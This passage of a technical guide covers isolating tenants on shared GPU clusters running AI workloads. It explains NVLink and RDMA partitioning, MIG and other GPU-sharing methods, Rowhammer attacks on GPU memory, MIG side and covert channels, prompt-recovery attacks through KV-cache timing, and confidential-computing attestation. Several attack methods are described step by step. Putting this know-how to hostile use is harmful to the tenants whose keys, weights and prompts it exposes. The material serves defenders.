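Google's version of gVisor runs only CUDA programs and lacks support for some GPU features, including RDMA and IMEX, which large jobs use to move data between machines. gVisor is therefore practical for a model server that fits on one of Google's nodes, but a poor choice for training across many nodes.

### Building virtual machines with several GPUs

Clipp used Kata with passthrough instead, and much of NVIDIA's usual software stopped working. The GPU Operator looked for a driver on the node, but passthrough had removed it. Clipp found the GPUs by scanning the server's PCI bus, which connects devices to the processor, and described them to Kubernetes in CDI files. NVIDIA's reference design now automates much of this with GPU Operator 26.3.0 or later.

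Virtual machines with eight GPUs also took more than 30 minutes to boot. Clipp reduced this to a few minutes by upgrading the kernel, attaching the GPUs before boot instead of afterwards, and using IOMMUFD, a newer Linux interface for assigning devices.

Yucesoy and Satzger, of the cloud company Ubicloud, also saw boots stall for minutes and sometimes for over an hour. They traced this to the 256 GB memory region that each B200 exposes. For eight GPUs, QEMU, the virtual machine software they used, has to map about 2 TB of addresses, and older versions do this very slowly. QEMU 10.1 fixes the problem. Red Hat's *Long Boot Times for VMs with GPUs in OpenShift Container Platform 4.19* reports delays of 10 to 30 minutes on the company's own Kubernetes product.

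A 30-minute start wastes four GPU-hours on an eight-GPU machine. That hardly matters for a training job that runs for weeks, but a model server may need extra copies within minutes when demand rises. Clipp considers inference the best use for this kind of service, so the fixes for slow starts are essential.

Yucesoy and Satzger also found that a virtual machine could detect a B200 correctly while CUDA failed to start. On a real server, the GPU sits behind several PCI bridges, but their first virtual machine connected it directly to the top of the bus. CUDA worked once they used QEMU to add a simulated port in between. NVIDIA's status tool had reported no fault, so operators should test passthrough by running a program on the GPU.

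DRA does not yet make this much simpler. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, last updated in July 2026, covers virtual machines run by KubeVirt, a Kubernetes extension. Passthrough in NVIDIA's DRA driver is still in alpha and off by default. The scheduler can also allocate the same GPU to both a container and a virtual machine. Only the first workload to claim the GPU starts, which keeps tenants from sharing it, but the other workload fails. The documentation suggests running containers and virtual machines on separate nodes.

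### Why NVLink and RDMA bypass network policy

Network policies work through filters in the node's kernel, and two technologies that large AI jobs rely on send data around it.

**NVLink** connects GPUs directly to one another. In an eight-GPU server, chips called NVSwitches link all the GPUs, so one can access another's memory without sending a network packet. **Remote direct memory access (RDMA)** lets network cards copy data between the memory of two machines. The kernel helps set up the part of memory that a program must open to this access, but doesn't handle the data afterwards.

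Two pods could therefore exchange data over these links even under a default-deny policy. Testing the policy with a forbidden web request would not reveal the problem, because that request uses the ordinary network.

Red Hat warns that assigning separate GPUs to tenants does not isolate the links between those GPUs. When tenants share a driver, the operator controls the software that determines which GPUs can access each other. Passthrough makes the problem more serious because each tenant controls the driver in its own virtual machine, so the operator needs to enforce the separation in the switches.

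### NVLink partitions inside a server

NVIDIA defines a partition as a set of GPUs that may communicate with each other over NVLink. A privileged program called Fabric Manager sets up partitions by programming the switches. Yucesoy and Satzger's system uses it each time a customer requests a virtual machine:

1. The system finds an unused partition of the right size and tells Fabric Manager to activate it.
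2. Fabric Manager changes the routes so that the partition's GPUs can reach one another but no others.
3. The system passes those GPUs to the virtual machine and starts it.
4. When the virtual machine stops, the system deactivates the partition.

Fabric Manager numbers GPUs differently from the PCI bus. If the operator's software mixed up the two numbering schemes, it could give a tenant a GPU from another tenant's partition, and the switches would then connect the two tenants.

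Tenants must not control Fabric Manager on a shared server. OpenNebula, a cloud management platform, runs it in a separate service virtual machine that controls the switches, which are hidden from the tenants' machines. Clipp used the same arrangement. An attacker who took over the service machine could presumably reconnect the tenants' GPUs, so that machine needs as much protection as the node itself.

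Partitions make GPU allocation somewhat less flexible. NVIDIA's eight-GPU layout allows one group of eight, two of four, four of two, or single GPUs. The groups of four are fixed as GPUs 1–4 and 5–8. If two small jobs occupy GPUs 1 and 5, six GPUs are free, but nobody can start a four-GPU virtual machine. The operator can avoid this by packing small jobs into the same half of the server.

Sharing switches also limits tenants' choice of driver. Yucesoy and Satzger found that the driver in each virtual machine must exactly match the operator's version of Fabric Manager. An operator who updates Fabric Manager therefore has to coordinate the change with every tenant on the server. This weakens one of Red Hat's reasons for recommending virtual machines, which is that each tenant can have its own driver version.

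NVIDIA's DRA driver can choose GPUs from a single partition and activate that partition automatically. It won't prepare a set of GPUs that doesn't exactly match a partition, so a scheduling error causes a failed start instead of a leak. This feature is in alpha too, and Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning* says the feature doesn't support the GPU Operator's default configuration.

### Links between servers

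NVLink can also connect GPUs in different servers. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs across several nodes, so placing two tenants on different nodes does not necessarily separate their GPUs. A service called IMEX coordinates access to GPU memory between those nodes. NVIDIA's ComputeDomain, a Kubernetes object, creates a temporary IMEX group for one workload. Each pod in the workload receives a device file that gives it access to the group.

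A ComputeDomain prevents ordinary pods from joining another workload's group. It probably offers less protection against an attacker with root on a node, who controls that node's IMEX service. Tenants who don't trust each other should therefore also have separate partitions in the NVLink switches.

RDMA networks have their own partitions. On InfiniBand, a common network for AI clusters, every packet carries a partition key, and a port rejects packets whose key isn't on its list. A central manager assigns the keys. Operators that use RDMA over Ethernet can separate tenants with virtual networks in the switches. Isambard-AI's numbered domains work similarly.

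These partitions work only if tenants can't choose their own. An attacker with root on a node can probably use any partition the network lets that node join, so the switches should admit each node only to the partitions its current workloads need. The operator should remove that access before giving the node to another tenant.

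## Sharing a GPU or a model server between tenants

Partitions in NVLink switches and RDMA networks separate tenants on different GPUs, but they don't help when two tenants share one GPU. Operators divide an NVIDIA GPU in four main ways, and the differences matter most when a tenant is careless or hostile.

| Method | Memory | Faults | Caches and memory bandwidth | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
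| Time-slicing | Separate addresses, no limit on how much a pod takes | Can reach other pods | Shared | Processes take turns |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Separate addresses, optional limits | A fatal fault reaches every program on the GPU | Shared | Programs run at once, with optional limits |
| HAMi | Limits for each pod, set in software | No added protection | Shared | Limits for each pod, set in software |
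| MIG | A hardware slice for each partition | Stay within the partition | Separate | Separate processors |

### How each method works

With **time-slicing**, the GPU switches rapidly between different programs. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains how an administrator sets this up by making each GPU appear several times:

```yaml
sharing:
  timeSlicing:
    renameByDefault: true
    failRequestsGreaterThanOne: true
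    resources:
    - name: nvidia.com/gpu
      replicas: 4
```

A node with one GPU now advertises four, and Kubernetes can give each to a different pod. Both `true` settings are off by default. The first renames a shared GPU from `nvidia.com/gpu` to `nvidia.com/gpu.shared`, so admission rules and quotas can treat it separately. If this setting is off, a pod configured for a dedicated GPU can get a shared one without warning. The second setting rejects requests for more than one share, because extra shares don't guarantee extra computing time.

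With time-slicing, the GPU gives equal time to each process, not each pod, so if one pod runs nine busy processes and another runs one, the second pod gets a tenth of the GPU's time. NVIDIA warns that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation between pods. Each process still has its own GPU address space, so it can't normally read another's data, but one pod can fill the GPU's memory and leave none for the rest.

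**MPS** runs several programs on a GPU at the same time, which helps when each is too small to keep the GPU busy. An administrator can cap each program's memory and the share of the GPU's threads it uses. The thread cap doesn't reserve processors for a program, so two programs may still compete for the same ones.

The main danger with MPS is that one program's crash can disrupt the others. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, a fatal GPU fault in one program affects every program on that GPU, and all of them must exit before the GPU accepts new work. The fault can also spread to a second GPU if one of the affected programs uses both. Stopping a program with Ctrl-C at the wrong moment can also corrupt the others. A hostile tenant could cause these failures repeatedly.

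MPS normally serves one Linux user at a time. A multi-user mode lifts this restriction, but NVIDIA tells administrators to use it only if they can safely ignore isolation between users. MPS therefore suits cooperating processes that belong to one tenant.

**HAMi** is open-source software that limits how much GPU memory and compute each pod can use. CNCF, which hosts the project, says it works with accelerators from several vendors. On NVIDIA GPUs, HAMi loads a library into the container that intercepts calls to the CUDA driver and refuses those that would exceed the limit. A hostile program could try to bypass the library and call the driver directly, so these limits protect better against accidental overuse than against attacks.

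**MIG** divides a GPU's hardware into partitions. NVIDIA's *Concepts* describes eight memory slices and seven compute slices on an A100, which an administrator combines to form each partition. On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, the smallest partition is `1g.10gb`, which has one compute slice and 10 GB of memory. NVIDIA's *Introduction* says each partition has its own part of the GPU's main cache, its own memory controllers and the paths between them. One tenant therefore can't slow another by filling the cache or using up the memory bandwidth.

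NVIDIA calls a MIG partition with its own memory a GPU instance. An administrator can split a GPU instance into compute instances, but these share its memory. Pods can also share a GPU instance through time-slicing, but they then have no memory or fault isolation from each other. To get the full separation MIG offers, each tenant needs a whole GPU instance without time-slicing.

### Data left in GPU memory

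In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast store next to the processors, when they switched from one program to another. An attacker's program could read data the previous program had left there.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers recovered about 5.5 MB of data each time the victim's program ran a task on the GPU. One query to a language model with seven billion parameters leaked about 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the model's answer closely. AMD addressed the flaw with a mode that administrators had to turn on. The researchers did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs.

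Google Cloud's rule of rebooting between mutually untrusted workloads deals with data left in the GPU's main memory. The rule can't work on a GPU that several tenants are using at once, because a reboot would stop all their workloads.

### Damaging or stealing a neighbour's data with bit flips

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program repeatedly opens one row fast enough, charge can leak from neighboring rows and flip some of their bits. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write.

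*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer works on a discrete graphics card. The attacker first searches its own GPU memory for cells that flip, then releases that memory so that the victim's data lands there, and hammers the neighbouring rows. The attacker and victim shared the GPU through time-slicing.

"GPUHammer" found only eight bit flips, but a single flip was enough to reduce accuracy by 56–80% in five image-recognition models. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, in which five bits set the scale. Flipping the highest of those five bits can turn a weight of 0.05 into about 3,277.

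The team's next attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), could also read data. It targeted the GPU's page tables, which record which parts of physical memory each program can use. The researchers flipped a bit in one of the attacker's own entries so that it pointed to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker could then edit that table to gain access to all the GPU's memory. On a time-sliced GPU, the researchers stole encryption keys and language-model weights from other processes. They also gained root on the node by changing data that the GPU driver trusted.

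Both attacks relied on the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) being off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on workstation GPUs, where it takes about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Turning ECC on stopped both attacks, and NVIDIA recommended doing so.

ECC doesn't reliably stop the third. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows used to divert the memory's defences. With ECC off, this produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as earlier attacks. Some flips were close together, and the GPU's ECC can correct only one flip in each 16 bytes and detect two. If there are three, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

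| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | Most serious result | Effect of ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Stops it |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Read other processes' memory and gained root on the node | Stops it |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Gained root on a node with ECC on | Makes it slower and harder |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three cards were rented, and the cloud provider gave no option to turn ECC on. The A6000 experiment had a single tenant, so it shows that an untrusted program can take over the node with ECC on, but it doesn't show the theft of another tenant's data under those conditions. Finding usable bits took about four days, and the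 attack on the GPU's page tables then took less than two minutes.

Crashing the GPU is easier. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error killed every program on the card. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would cause about 5.5 hours of downtime a day if each recovery takes 18 minutes.

All four cards use GDDR6 memory. Large models are usually trained on GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use HBM instead, and GPUThor caused no flips on the HBM cards tested. This is encouraging but doesn't prove those cards are safe. Lin and colleagues think the A100's error handling would not stop a takeover if someone found a way to cause three flips together.

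A driver update can't fully fix the problem. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, relays NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC and the IOMMU. The IOMMU limits the memory a GPU can reach, which blocks some routes to root, but one of GPUThor's worked with it on. NVIDIA also advises watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, though a hostile tenant can read the count of repaired errors too and use it to find cells that flip. The researchers planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, so operators should not put untrusted tenants together on these cards.

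### Leaks across MIG partitions and NVLink

Programs can also leak information through timing. In a side channel, an attacker learns about a victim from small changes in the speed of something they share. In a covert channel, two programs deliberately use such changes to send each other data. A malicious software package in a training job could use a covert channel to get a key out even when the network policy blocks all its connections.

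*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports both kinds across MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU can use the CPU's memory, and hardware counters record how often it reads each page. After 256 reads, the driver moves the page to the GPU's own memory. All the GPU's MIG partitions share a limited supply of these counters.

A covert channel sends one bit as follows:

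1. The receiver reads a page 254 times, two short of the threshold.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads hundreds of other pages, which takes over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver reads its page twice more. If the driver moves the page, the bit was 0. If not, the bit was 1.

This method carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. At that speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds and sending 140 GB of model weights would take about four years, so the channel is a serious threat to keys but hardly any threat to the weights of a large model.

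The side channels needed no cooperation from the victim. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured how long the shared driver took to move their own memory pages while another partition ran a language model. They used the delays to identify the model with around 90% accuracy and to estimate the length of the text it was processing to within 4.6 tokens on average, but they did not recover the text.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. Operators probably shouldn't wait for a patch. ECC wouldn't prevent the attack, because the attack doesn't corrupt memory. The attack depends on how the GH200 moves pages between its CPU and GPU, so it doesn't show that an H100 in an ordinary server has the same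 leak.

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, an earlier survey (2024), describes a covert channel between MIG partitions through a cache of recently used memory addresses, which MIG did not properly divide.

Giving tenants different GPUs doesn't remove every channel between them if NVLink connects the GPUs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) demonstrated attacks between GPUs in older NVIDIA DGX servers, whose Pascal and Volta GPUs don't support MIG. *NVBleed* (2025) found that two generations of NVLink leaked information through delays when two programs shared a link and through counters that recorded traffic. One of its attacks worked across virtual machines. The NVLink partitions covered earlier should close the direct routes between tenants' GPUs, but tenants may still compete inside a shared switch.

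### Whether MIG can separate hostile tenants

NVIDIA recommends MIG to cloud providers and says it keeps one customer from affecting another's work. CNCF's August 2026 article instead recommends giving each untrusted tenant a whole GPU, as noted earlier, and reserving partitions for workloads that trust one another. According to the article, operators preparing for confidential computing, which encrypts data in use, already do this.

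The two positions partly concern different kinds of isolation. NVIDIA emphasises steady performance and fault containment, and MIG's separate memory and caches are strong evidence that it provides both. But a hostile tenant looks for anything the partitions still share. The published attacks across MIG partitions exploited timing leaks, and none described here read another partition's memory directly.

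The larger weakness is the driver, which MIG tenants share, as Red Hat points out. Tenants who each have a whole GPU also share it if they run in ordinary containers on the same node, so CNCF's advice doesn't remove this risk by itself.

An operator can assign each MIG partition to its own virtual machine using vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines. Each tenant then has its own guest driver, but the software that manages the GPU for all of them becomes a shared target for attackers. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested containers because the GH200 doesn't support this setup.

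MIG in ordinary containers is therefore reasonable for teams in one company but a poor choice for unrelated tenants. MIG with virtual machines could suit paying customers who can accept that another tenant might learn which model they run and roughly how long their prompts are. A customer with valuable keys or weights should have a whole GPU, either passed through to a virtual machine or on a separate node.

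### What a whole GPU for each tenant costs

Suppose seven tenants each need one-seventh of a GPU all day. With MIG, they fit on one GPU and fully use its processors. Without sharing, they need seven GPUs, each about 14% used.

The six extra GPUs cost $120 an hour at roughly $20 each, the list price used in the earlier estimate for Sandman. That is about $1.05 million a year, or $150,000 for each tenant. A tenant with weights worth $50 million would find this worth paying if it lowers the yearly chance of losing them by at least 0.3 percentage points. It is never worth paying to protect data worth $10,000, because the yearly cost is more than the data is worth.

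The operator could also group tenants by trust. If five of the seven belong to one company and the other two are strangers, three GPUs are enough, and average use is 33%.

MIG often saves less than in the first calculation, because the tenants' models also have to fit in memory. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists the smallest partition as 23 GB on a B200, which is enough, and 10 GB on an H100, which is not. The H100 also offers a 20 GB partition with one compute slice, but only four fit on a GPU, so the seven tenants would need two H100s and would use only half of the compute slices.

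A MIG partition also can't use another partition's idle capacity. If each tenant is busy only a third of the time, two-thirds of the computing power goes unused even when the GPU is fully partitioned. Time-slicing would let tenants share that idle time, but without hardware isolation. A smaller GPU for each tenant might be the cheapest safe choice, though many smaller cards use the GDDR6 memory that Rowhammer affects. Running an untrusted tenant on one of these cards still requires ECC and a virtual machine to protect the node.

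### How a model server reuses earlier prompts

Tenants who only need to query the same model can share one model server, which loads the weights once, so they don't need separate GPU partitions.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The server keeps them in a key-value (KV) cache so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token of the answer.

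The keys and values for a stretch of text depend only on that text and the text before it. If two prompts begin with the same instructions, the server can calculate the keys and values for those instructions once and reuse them for the second prompt, as vLLM and SGLang do to save time.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how a server recognises a repeated beginning. The server divides a prompt into blocks of *B* tokens and gives each block a label made with a hash function *H*, which turns any input into a short code:

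*h*₀ = *H*(first *B* tokens)

*h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, next *B* tokens)

Each block's label includes the previous block's label, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. With 16-token blocks, two prompts that share their first 40 tokens have two full blocks in common, so the server reuses 32 tokens. The labels don't identify who sent the prompt, so one tenant's request can match blocks that another tenant's request created.

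### Learning another tenant's prompt from response times

A reused beginning makes the first word of the answer arrive sooner. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes how an attacker can use this delay, called the time to first token:

1. The attacker guesses how another tenant's prompt might begin, often with help from a language model.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the server and measures the time to first token.
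3. A quick answer suggests that the server already had that text in its cache.
4. The attacker adds more text to a successful guess and tries again.

Suppose a hospital's software starts every prompt with "Summarise the test results for" followed by a patient's name. An attacker who knows the template could try a list of names to learn which patients the hospital asked about. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the server, so MIG, a sandboxed runtime or a virtual machine around the server would not stop the attack.

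If a prompt starts with a long random number, an attacker who can't guess the number can't test guesses about the text after it. A failed guess also puts the attacker's own text in the cache, so a fast response when the attacker repeats that guess doesn't show that it was correct.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that an attacker could recover prompts one token at a time from SGLang, which can match text token by token. It suggests reusing text only in larger units. The attacker must then guess several tokens at once, which is much harder for free text but may not be much harder for a name in a known template.

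*CacheSolidarity* finds that the strength of the leak depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the server is. A short match on a small model saves so little time that ordinary delays may hide the difference. An operator can measure the difference on its own server by sending the same long prompt from two test accounts.

### Separate caches and their cost

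Giving each tenant a separate cache ends this leak between tenants. The server doesn't need to divide the memory physically. It can add a secret value for each tenant to the first label:

*h*₀ = *H*(tenant's secret, first *B* tokens)

vLLM can keep tenants from sharing cached prompt blocks through a request field called `cache_salt`. The field's value becomes part of the first block's label, and every later label incorporates the first, so blocks from tenants with different values never match, even when their prompts are identical. The gateway that checks tenants' identities should fill in the field and overwrite any value a tenant supplies. Otherwise, an attacker who learned another tenant's value could use it to share that tenant's cache.

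*Mirage* (2026) identifies the drawback of separate caches as the server being unable to reuse its work on text that tenants have in common. Suppose 100 tenants use an assistant whose instructions are 2,000 tokens long, and the server processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second. The server takes 0.2 seconds to process the instructions, which it does once if the tenants share a cache but separately for each tenant if they don't. Tenants who send prompts constantly would hardly notice, because their copies stay in the cache, but occasional users might wait the extra 0.2 seconds every time.

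The copies also take up GPU memory. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, each token uses 128 KiB of cache, so one copy of the instructions uses about 0.26 GB. A hundred copies would use about 26 GB, a third of the memory on an 80 GB GPU. The server would then have less room for active conversations and would have to discard and recalculate cached text more often.

An operator can avoid most of this overhead by sharing only the cached blocks of text that it wrote. The server labels the blocks of the common instructions without a secret, then adds the tenant's secret to the first block that contains the tenant's own text. A quick answer would then reveal only that someone had recently used the common instructions. This works as long as the operator correctly marks where the common instructions end and never puts customer data in them.

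Delaying quick answers to hide the timing difference is less attractive because it gives up the cache's speed. It may also not be enough, because *Mirage* assumes an attacker can study the timing of the whole answer as it arrives, not just the first token.

Separate caches don't close every timing channel. *Mirage* cites other research on speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation but can make its timing vary with the content. Someone watching the network can also learn about an answer from the sizes of encrypted messages when the server sends it token by token. Sending several tokens together would hide some of this information, but the text would appear less smoothly.

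## Protecting weights and data from the machine's operator

Separate prompt caches stop tenants from learning about one another's prompts, but whoever runs the server can still read them all. None of the controls covered so far stops a node or cluster administrator from reading containers' memory. Even a sandbox in an ordinary virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read their memory. Encrypting disks and network traffic doesn't protect weights in memory, because a model server has to decrypt them to use them.

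In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe a three-sided problem. They work at Confidential.ai, which builds systems for running Kubernetes workloads in encrypted memory. Suppose a hospital sends prompts to a service that runs another company's model on rented machines. The model's owner doesn't want anyone to copy the weights. The service wants to hide its workloads from the cloud provider. The hospital doesn't want either of them to read its prompts. Contracts usually address all three concerns, but they can't physically stop an engineer with hypervisor access from copying memory.

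### Encrypted virtual machines and attestation

A trusted execution environment is a processor mode that encrypts a workload's memory and keeps the machine's operator from reading it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do this for a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The hypervisor can still start and stop the VM, but it never has the encryption key.

NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection to models running on a GPU. It keeps the host from reading the GPU's memory and encrypts data traveling between the CPU and the GPU. It works only with a CPU that supports confidential VMs.

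The model's owner also needs to know that the workload is running in a confidential VM with the right software. Attestation provides signed evidence of both. As the VM starts, the processor computes a hash of the VM's initial software, called a measurement, which changes if the software does. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, so the operator can't simply write a false report.

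### How a model's key reaches the server

The owner encrypts the weights, stores them with the cloud provider and keeps the key. In C8s, Confidential.ai's design for Kubernetes, a component called the Certificate Distribution Service (CDS) checks evidence and passes on requests for keys. It runs in a confidential VM itself. The recommended process has six steps:

1. A confidential VM starts, and the processor measures its software.
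2. The model server's pod creates a pair of keys in encrypted memory. It can share the public key, but the private key stays there.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, a hash of the public key and a random number from the CDS, which shows that the report is new. The GPU adds evidence that it is in confidential mode.
4. The CDS checks the signatures, the firmware version and whether the measurement is on a list of expected values. It also checks the container image and whether this workload may have this model's key.
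5. The CDS forwards the request to a service that the model's owner runs. That service checks the evidence again and encrypts the model's key with the pod's public key.
6. The pod decrypts the key, downloads the weights and decrypts them in memory.

The model's key reaches the CDS in readable form only if the owner's key-management system can't encrypt a key for a particular pod. In that case, C8s lets the readable key pass briefly through the CDS's memory, where an attacker who controlled the CDS could take it.

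A matching measurement shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. If each pod has its own confidential VM, the measurement also leaves out the container image, because the pod downloads it after starting. C8s can address this by including a list of permitted images in the measured configuration, but every change to the list changes the measurement. It can instead include the customer's signing key, so the customer can approve new images without changing the measurement.

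### When the control plane is untrusted

Someone who controls the API server could read keys from Secrets or start a malicious container beside the model server. In a managed service, the cloud provider runs the control plane, and customers can't request evidence of what software it is running.

The open-source Confidential Containers project puts each pod in its own confidential VM. An agent in the VM produces the evidence, and a key broker releases secrets only if the evidence passes verification. The control plane can still choose where the pod runs, but it can't get those secrets by starting a different VM. Asad and colleagues argue that this approach is a poor fit for large single-tenant clusters because each workload has to be adapted to the confidential runtime.

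C8s also uses one confidential VM per pod by default, but it can put a whole node in one instead.

| | Confidential VM for each pod | Confidential VM for each node |
|---|---|---|
| Pods on the same machine | Separate kernels and encrypted memory | Share a kernel |
| Image check | Inside the pod's VM | On the node, before a container starts |
| GPUs | A whole GPU or hardware partition for each pod | Pods can share a GPU |
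| Overhead | A few hundred megabytes per pod, and time to start each VM | Little for each extra pod |

In both arrangements, the CDS gives a pod a certificate only after checking its evidence, and pods use these certificates to encrypt their traffic to each other. If the control plane directs requests to an attacker's pod, the connection fails because that pod has no valid certificate. The certificates last for hours, and a pod must pass attestation again to renew one. C8s also keeps model keys out of Kubernetes Secrets.

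Asad and colleagues conclude that a hostile control plane can disrupt workloads but can't read their data. This may be too strong for the node-level arrangement. An image check controls which images start, but the API server can also change a container's arguments or ask the kubelet to run a command in an existing container. The paper's list of control-plane attacks includes neither. Anyone adopting this arrangement should try to open a shell in the model server through the API and confirm that the node blocks it.

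The cluster's operator also signs the list of approved software. The CDS lets outsiders read the current list and the previous one, so a model's owner can look for unexpected additions. A complete history is planned but not yet available. The paper includes no performance measurements or security tests of C8s. According to the paper, the two ways of restricting images in pod-level VMs are used for only a few workloads.

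### Malicious code and lost availability

Memory encryption doesn't protect a workload from malicious code in the same virtual machine, because the processor decrypts memory for all software running there. If a model server's approved image includes a malicious package, the server passes attestation, receives the key and exposes the weights to that package. The default-deny network policy described earlier may stop the package from sending them out.

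With one confidential VM per node, pods also remain exposed to one another through kernel flaws such as Copy Fail, so Asad and colleagues recommend at most one tenant per node. They also leave out of scope processor side channels and attempts to copy a model's behaviour by sending it many queries.

The operator can still refuse to start a VM, disconnect it or turn it off. A company training a model on someone else's machines therefore needs to store encrypted checkpoints where the operator can't delete them. With C8s, new pods also can't join the encrypted network if every copy of the CDS fails, though existing pods keep working until their certificates expire.

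### What confidential mode costs

The slowdown from confidential mode depends heavily on the software and on how much data the GPUs exchange. The inference figures here compare tokens per second with the mode on and off.

| Work | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on a rented machine | One H100 | 15–17% fewer tokens |
| Inference with standard SGLang | One B200 | 34–39% fewer |
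| Inference with modified SGLang | One B200 | Median of 1.2% fewer across ten prompt and answer lengths, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference, long answers | Four B200s | 1.5% fewer |
| Inference, long answers | Eight B200s | About 3% fewer |
| Inference, short answers | Eight B200s | 14% fewer |
| Training | Eight B200s | Steps took 11% and 13% longer in two tests, and 24% longer in a third that used 8-bit numbers |

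The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports larger throughput gaps, 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the difference by the slower, confidential result. Confidential inference also made the average wait for the first token 22–28% longer.

The delay grew sharply near the server's limit. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for the larger model's first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because the confidential server had already reached its maximum throughput. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic. They ran the tests with Secure Boot off, so the results don't establish that the setup was secure.

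The B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They also work at Confidential.ai, which benefits if the cost looks low, but they compared both modes on the same machine and published the poor results too. On one GPU, most of the delay came from sending commands. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and vLLM sent about 185 for each round of tokens:

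185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

The measured time for a round rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, close to this estimate. Grouping commands and copying results on a separate thread removed most of the delay. Copying on a separate thread was not yet standard in serving software when the paper came out in June 2026, so an operator should check for it before buying extra GPUs.

With several GPUs, confidential mode also encrypts traffic over NVLink. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. During training, they exchange data throughout the run. If a 30-day run on eight GPUs took 13% longer, it would need about four more days, adding roughly $15,000 at the $20 per GPU-hour used earlier.

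Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training on one GPU or across several servers. Confidential mode on their machine blocks direct RDMA between GPUs and network cards, so data has to go through the processors at both ends. Large training jobs depend on that direct path and could slow down by well over 13%. Models also load more slowly. At the measured rates of 3.5 GB per second with confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it, copying 140 GB of weights to a GPU would take 40 seconds instead of about three.

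### Attacks that need physical access

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. Someone who watches the encrypted data can therefore recognise repeated values and work out what some of them mean.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent less than $1,000 to build an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and the server. The attack also requires control of the host's kernel, to steer the right data through the monitored module. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

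On a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that certifies attestation reports, which let them sign reports for software running without any protection. They also reused NVIDIA evidence from a different computer to make an unprotected GPU workload pass attestation. An attacker could use such a forged report to have a model's key released to them without breaking into the owner's real server. On AMD, the team recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM.

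The manufacturers do not plan to mitigate these physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the attacks fall outside the protection the company promises. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

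TEE.fail only observed memory. Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, could change it, but only on servers with older DDR4 modules. *DDRop*, published in September 2026, can interfere with current DDR5 memory using parts that cost $159 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). An attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can then work remotely if they control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

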